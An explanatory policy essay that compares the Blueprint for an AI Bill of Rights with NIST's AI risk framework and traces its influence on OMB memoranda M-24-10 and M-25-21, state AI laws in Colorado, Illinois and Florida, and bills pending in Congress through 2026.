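A mortgage algorithm falls under both the Blueprint and NIST's definition of an AI system. A program that only gathers tenants' rent records, without scoring anyone, falls under the Blueprint but probably not under NIST's definition. A model that predicts when a factory machine will break down meets NIST's definition but would normally fall outside the Blueprint. So the definitions do differ, and each covers some systems that the other doesn't. But a mortgage lender can follow both documents at once, since neither requires anything the other forbids.

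NIST's list of what makes AI trustworthy overlaps heavily with the Blueprint's principles. Its items on safety, reliability, fairness, privacy, transparency and explanation all have counterparts in the Blueprint. NIST also lists security and resilience, which the Blueprint does not treat as a separate principle. The chance to opt out and deal with a human being appears only in the Blueprint.

"Conflict" is too strong a word for the differences between the Blueprint and NIST's AI framework, but companies had some reason to be annoyed. In FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe 'conflicting definitions' in NIST AI framework*, an anonymous regulation expert complained that the Blueprint does not distinguish between a company that builds a system and one that only uses it. OSTP did usually address "designers, developers, and deployers" together, whereas NIST discussed how a developer and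 a user can see different risks in the same model. A bank that has bought its mortgage software needs to know which tests it is responsible for. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services also saw inconsistencies, but doubted that the definitions had massive implications while the documents were nonbinding. She said they would matter a great deal in rules that created liability.

The chairmen had a stronger objection to the process. NIST had asked for public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and held three well-attended workshops. OSTP consulted widely, but Lucas and Comer were right that it had not put successive drafts through this kind of open review.

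The comparison may soon need redoing because NIST is revising *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), according to a notice above the framework's online text. The revision comes after the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These removals could widen the gap on fairness.

### Rights and risks

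Part of the disagreement reflects an older argument about whether to regulate by risk or by rights. NIST defined risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and a risk-based regulator uses that measure to focus on the most serious dangers. A rights-based regulator starts from a minimum that everyone is owed.

Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly cuts off 5 of its 100,000 claimants each year. A risk manager could reasonably decide that the error rate is low and spend money on other problems instead of fixing it. On a rights-based view, each of those five people is still owed an explanation and access to a person who can restore their payments.

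Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, call this debate misdirected. Both are law or technology scholars at Berkeley, and Deirdre Mulligan worked at OSTP in 2023 and 2024, so she is partly defending her former office. They argue that a risk assessment must first settle which values are at risk, and that unless someone does this openly, managers tend to fall back on efficiency. Listing rights is not enough either, because rights can clash. For example, a lender needs to know applicants' race to test its algorithm for racial bias, but a privacy rule discourages it from collecting such sensitive information. Mulligan and Bamberger want the agencies that know each field to manage its risks, starting from the rights at stake.

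The two federal documents mostly support them. OSTP wrote that protective measures should be "proportionate" to the harm or risk of harm, which is risk-based language, and NIST described its framework as "rights-preserving". At the framework's launch, Nelson (2023), in *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson*, called threats to rights "one critical category of risks" and the documents "complementary frameworks". One difference remains, which is that NIST explicitly declined to prescribe how much risk is tolerable. Under a voluntary framework, the organisation that made the mistake usually decides whether the agency can write off those five claimants.

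### The wrong dangers

The catastrophic-risk approach concerns which dangers deserve attention, which is a separate question from whether a law should be based on rights or on risk. A risk-based law could cover only loans and hiring, and a right to life could justify strict controls on the most powerful models.

Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argued in a 2025 law review article that governments have a duty to act on existential risk from AI now, because waiting for conclusive evidence "may prove too late". Mulligan and Bamberger, who quote them, give the examples of AI that gives large numbers of people access to biological weapons and AI whose aims diverge from human interests. They also quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to take the licence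 away.

This reasoning exposes a weakness in the Blueprint. Most of its protections are for people who face a decision and can ask for an explanation or appeal. Those protections would not help someone killed in an engineered epidemic, where there is no decision to explain or appeal. Lander and Nelson also started from harms that had already happened, and that approach leaves out an irreversible catastrophe until it is too late to prevent it.

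An unlikely harm can also have a high expected toll if it is large enough. If a technology had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, even though in almost every year nobody would die.

One reply is that the result depends on a probability that is very hard to estimate. If the probability is 1 in 10 million, the expected toll falls to 10. The harms described in the Blueprint require no such estimate. A company's AI cameras penalised its delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost them bonuses. A policing algorithm learned partly from earlier arrests, so it kept sending officers back to neighbourhoods they already visited regularly, even when crime was higher elsewhere. Someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely can accept all of this and still give these harms a lower priority.

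The other reply is that rights can protect people from stronger systems too. The White House's *Examples of automated systems* extends the Blueprint to systems that "may not yet exist". The Blueprint's safety principle covers foreseeable misuse and danger to whole communities, and includes the option of not releasing a system. Read literally, the principle applies to a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

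That is a good defense of the principle, but OSTP's practical advice fits general-purpose models less well. It told companies to compare a system with the procedure it replaces, and a general-purpose model may replace no single procedure. The Universal Guidelines, which Kisselburgh and Rotenberg helped write in 2018, were more direct and included a duty to shut a system down if human control is no longer possible, in anything from power grids to semi-autonomous weapons. A document about rights can therefore deal with loss of control, but OSTP did not include a duty in those terms.

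The Biden administration addressed these dangers separately, through an AI Safety Institute. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. That November it formed a task force to test advanced models for risks including biological, nuclear and cyber threats. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 and narrowed its agenda. One government could evidently do both kinds of work, although they may compete for staff and political attention.

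Mulligan and Bamberger oppose a special AI regulator like the one Altman proposed. They argue that a handful of very rich companies would have a strong incentive to capture it, and that it would take decisions away from agencies that understand medicine or housing. By May 2025, Altman himself was asking for "light touch" federal rules. Mulligan and Bamberger's argument is persuasive for a mortgage algorithm but weaker for a general-purpose model that no existing agency has to approve. They acknowledge one exception to the focus on particular uses: the Biden administration examined the models themselves when they were powerful and anyone could download them.

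Lander's remark at Stanford about concentrating on systems whose decisions help or harm people described his office's priorities and doesn't show what he thought about catastrophic risk. Nelson said more in *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy* (Hendrix, 2025), where she described the Paris AI summit that February as a slight turn away from a "narrow AI safety" frame. She rejected the idea that people need a doctorate in computer science to have a say in how companies build and use AI, and worried that the government would end up with more AI and less accountability. But she had also just published a paper with 30 others on how independent researchers could find flaws in highly capable general-purpose models, so she does not oppose testing them.

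## What the Blueprint changed in federal and state policy

Engler's defence of the Blueprint depended on federal agencies doing the enforcement that OSTP could not. In October 2023, a year after the Blueprint was published, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold at Virginia Commonwealth University began checking whether the government had followed it. They searched the public records of 15 federal departments. *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (2024) reports that five had mentioned the Blueprint by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve, including those five, had done work since October 2022 that matched at least one of its principles.

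Much of that work had other causes. The Department of Health and Human Services had published an AI strategy in January 2021 and a "Trustworthy AI Playbook" that September, partly in response to orders from Trump's first term. The Energy Department released its own risk playbook two months before the Blueprint. Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022, but under Executive Order 13960, which Trump had signed two years earlier. ChatGPT's release eight weeks after the Blueprint also gave every department a reason to think about AI. Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint's effect on the departments was "limited to non-existent".

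A search like this can miss a good deal, because departments have to respond openly to an executive order, but an official who reads a white paper and then changes a contract has no reason to cite it. Lage and colleagues acknowledged this and said that a proper test would need interviews and a search of smaller offices and independent agencies. The independent agencies matter most here because the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission are outside the 15 departments and have more power over lenders and employers than most of the departments do.

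The count of twelve is also unreliable. It implies three exceptions, but Lage and colleagues named only two, Interior and Transportation, and later called Transportation the "lone laggard". The count of five is more reliable, but it measures citation rather than influence.

### What agencies were already doing

Engler had taken a more favorable view in Lawfare in November 2022, listing agency work on commercial surveillance, hiring, credit, health care, educational technology and property valuation. Most of that work had started before the Blueprint came out. The housing department's group on property appraisals published its plan in March 2022. In May, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued guidance on hiring software and disability, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they must explain why they refused credit even when an algorithm made the decision.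 The Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry into commercial surveillance in August.

The later items were mostly promises. The Department of Health and Human Services planned to issue principles for health care algorithms, and perhaps rules through Medicare. The Education Department expected to release a first report on AI in teaching early in 2023 and published it that May. Lage and colleagues found several of the Blueprint's themes in the report, including privacy, explanation and keeping humans involved.

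OSTP tried out drafts of the Blueprint on agencies while writing it, so ideas could have moved in either direction during 2022, even before publication. Still, the Blueprint came out in October and can't be given much credit for guidance issued in May.

### How parts of the Blueprint became binding

The clearest evidence of the Blueprint's influence is *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in 2023. Section 2 only listed the Blueprint among "important steps that have already been taken" on civil rights, but Section 10 directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum practices for federal uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety.

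Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, quote the key passage, under which OMB was to include, where appropriate, practices "derived from" the Blueprint and the NIST framework. There were six:

- consulting the public;
- assessing the quality of data;
- assessing and reducing disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination;
- giving notice that AI is in use;
- monitoring systems after release;
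- offering human consideration and a remedy to people who receive an adverse decision.

OMB carried this out in March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024). The memorandum classed the most consequential AI systems as "safety-impacting" or "rights-impacting." Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply its minimum practices to these systems, get an extension or waiver, or stop using them.

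For either kind of system, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, monitor it and train its operators. If the system affected rights, the agency also had to look for discrimination, consult affected communities, tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and give them a way to reach a human. People could opt out in advance where practicable.

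Some of the wording comes directly from the Blueprint. Both documents cover systems that affect civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services, with nearly the same examples under each heading. Both call for testing that follows "domain-specific best practices, when available", in conditions that mirror real use as closely as possible, and for appeals through a "fallback and escalation system".

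Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memorandum, so she has an interest in showing that the Blueprint led to the memorandum. But anyone can compare the sentences in the two documents, and her work on both helps explain how wording from the Blueprint ended up in the memorandum.

OMB would have issued guidance without the Blueprint. Congress had required it in 2020 and again in 2022, and OMB released a draft two days after Biden signed his order, so it must have begun writing earlier. But the Blueprint affected what the guidance contained. Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB followed OSTP, not NIST, in naming the effects on people that every agency had to guard against.

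The memorandum was narrower than the Blueprint in some ways. It applied when an AI system's output was a "principal basis" for a decision, while the Blueprint also covered systems that were only one input among several. OMB mostly left out the privacy principle. Friedler and Selbst report anecdotally that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already covered it. Cody Venzke of the ACLU called the memorandum "an important step, but only a step", since national security agencies and state governments remained largely unchecked. The White House issued separate rules for national security systems that October, which banned some uses.

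Compliance was uneven. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 229 uses of AI, 145 of which affected rights or safety, and took extensions for almost all of those 145. The assessments it did finish were thorough. For a model that predicts which veterans are at risk of suicide, staff recorded that clinicians might rely on it too heavily, that it could be biased, and that its performance was getting worse but an update was coming.

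The Justice Department reported 240 uses of AI, 140 of them affecting rights or safety, and took no extensions. For every system in operation that it had to assess, it listed the key risks as "None". These systems included biometric tools and ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and has a known problem with false alerts. The memorandum covered federal law enforcement, which the Blueprint had largely exempted, but a department could apparently satisfy it on paper by entering "None" for the risks.

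### Lander's idea about purchasing

Lander and Nelson had suggested that the government refuse to buy AI that violated people's rights. The Blueprint left this out, but OMB brought it back in September 2024, after both had left the White House, with a separate memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18. Agencies had to make sure that any AI they bought for a use affecting rights or safety met the requirements of M-24-10. If a vendor kept its code secret, the agency could still test the product by querying it and studying the answers, or by sending the vendor test data and asking for the results.

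This gave companies that wanted federal customers a commercial reason to comply. The op-ed had gone further, proposing that contractors also be required to use compliant technology themselves. Under the memorandum, a firm selling benefits software to the government had to meet the standard for that product, but not for the algorithm it used to hire its own staff.

OMB's approach resembles Lander's proposal, but there is no evidence that OMB took the idea from him. Governments often use their buying power this way, and Congress had also asked for guidance on AI contracts.

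### What survived January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, along with Biden's orders on racial equity. Three days later he gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10. In a coalition letter, the ACLU (2025) asked OMB to keep the transparency rules, including notice to people harmed by an AI system.

OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), on 3 April. It told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks", adopt AI faster and prefer American products, but it kept much of the earlier policy. Friedler and Selbst found the definition of AI unchanged, including the rule that no system is too simple to count as AI. OMB merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI", and systems in it still need testing, impact assessments, monitoring and a process for appeals.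 Agencies must still stop using a system if they cannot reduce its risks properly.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* highlighted the role of chief AI officer, which the new memorandum retained. At least 57 agencies had appointed one by July 2024. A companion memorandum also kept the purchasing rule, requiring contracts for high-impact uses to comply with the minimum practices.

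| | Blueprint (2022) | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary, for government and business | Binding on federal agencies | Binding on federal agencies |
| Testing before use | Recommended | Required | Required |
| Discrimination | Prevent unjustified disparities | Reduce unlawful discrimination and harmful bias | Address effects that may break civil rights law |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Recommended | Required | Dropped |
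| Human review or appeal | Recommended | Required where practicable | Kept |
| Opting out in advance | Where appropriate | Where practicable | Dropped |

Suppose software at a benefits agency flags a veteran's claim as doubtful and the agency rejects it. Under M-24-10, the agency had to tell the veteran that AI had contributed to the decision. Under M-25-21, the veteran can still appeal, but the agency no longer has to disclose that AI contributed unless another law requires it. Lander and Nelson put the right to know first on their list because it is hard to contest an algorithm you don't know about.

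OMB also removed the words "equity" and "bias", and limited the duty on discrimination to what is already illegal. Friedler and Selbst think these changes were deliberate, not just a result of making the text about a third shorter. Later that month Trump signed an order declaring that "disparate impact", the legal theory that a practice can discriminate through its results without anyone intending it, violates the Constitution. Friedler and Selbst disagree that this is current law. The order still matters a great deal for algorithms, because their harms are often unintended, as with the hospital algorithm in the Blueprint.

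Agencies had a year to document their compliance and must publicly disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told FedScoop that the core requirements survived "on paper" but that it was not yet clear how faithfully agencies would apply them. The Justice Department's row of "None" under the stricter rules is a reason to share that doubt. Members of the public can do little if agencies fall short, because OMB specified that the memorandum creates no rights for them.

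The Blueprint itself now sits in an online archive of the Biden White House, under a banner describing the material as "frozen in time".

### The states

Neither memorandum applies to private lenders or employers, so new duties for them have come mainly from the states. Colorado went furthest with an act that Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. As passed, it covered AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care, insurance, education and some other areas. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, carry out impact assessments, and tell people when they used such a system. Anyone the system turned down could get the reasons, correct wrong data, and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

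Colorado's act would therefore have given legal force to most of what the Blueprint recommended for the woman whose mortgage application an algorithm rejected. She could not have sued under the act, since only the state's attorney general could enforce it. The act also had no general right to opt out in advance and no equivalent of the Blueprint's limits on collecting data. Colorado's legislators named the NIST framework, not the Blueprint, as a standard companies could follow, so the overlap doesn't show that they were working from OSTP's text.

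Business groups and Polis himself pressed for changes. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start date from February to the end of June 2026, so the 2024 text shows Colorado's original plan but may not match what companies there must do now.

Other states have passed narrower laws. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, including by using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. Employers must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. Maryland requires its state government to write rules for its own use of AI, much as OMB did for federal agencies.

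The Trump administration is trying to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in the order he criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination by name. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs courts to strike the laws down or Congress to override them. The White House sent Congress an outline for national legislation in March 2026, but no federal framework had left committee by August, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026). That month, civil rights advocates warned that the new federal policies could stop states from regulating discriminatory AI, as Brown (2026) reported in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*.

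### Florida's "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights"

Lander and Nelson's phrase reappeared in 2026 in Florida, where Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor, backed an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights." The state Senate passed it 35–2 in March, but the House refused to take it up. DeSantis called a special session for late April. The Senate passed the bill again, and it failed again in the House.

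The Florida bill was mainly about children and chatbots. It would have banned companion chatbots, which imitate an emotional relationship, from talking to minors without a parent's consent, and required them to remind users that they are not human (Caputo 2026, *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*). Parents could have opted their children out of AI tools at school, and elementary schools could have offered AI only under staff supervision, for translation or for pupils with disabilities. The bill also covered the use of people's likenesses.

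A few of these provisions resemble the Blueprint's, since the reminder is a kind of notice and the school rule is a kind of opt-out. But OSTP focused on systems that decide who gets a loan, a job or medical care, and the provisions Caputo lists would not help a rejected mortgage applicant. Florida's bill also included penalties, which the Blueprint lacked. A company would have had 45 days to fix a violation before facing a fine of $50,000, and might have owed up to $10,000 to a child to whom it recklessly gave access without consent.

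There is no evidence that DeSantis or the bill's sponsor drew on the Blueprint. "Bill of rights" is a popular label in American politics, and Obama had already used it for consumer privacy. The shared name shows at most that the idea of rights against AI appeals to people in both parties.

The bill failed mainly because of a dispute over whether states should regulate AI, not because of objections to parental consent. Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the Florida House, argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that each state should not write its own rules. The Trump administration had contacted him to discourage the bill.

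### What Congress is considering

The federal rules that Perez preferred do not exist yet. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump on the safety of the most capable models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

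The prominent proposals mostly follow the catastrophic-risk approach. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, as PBS News reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has proposed her own framework for addressing "catastrophic" risks from AI, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

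Some of the Democrats' plans are closer to Lander and Nelson's concerns. On the day that framework came out, a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, Law360 reported. That would give some force to the op-ed's right to recourse. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing legislation on independent testing, consumer safeguards and liability, EconoTimes reported, citing Reuters (*Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

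The bill closest to an enforceable version of the Blueprint is the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced in September 2024 and again in December 2025. It would ban discriminatory algorithms in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing, and require independent evaluations of algorithms before and after companies use them. It has not passed, and it will lapse if it is still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027.
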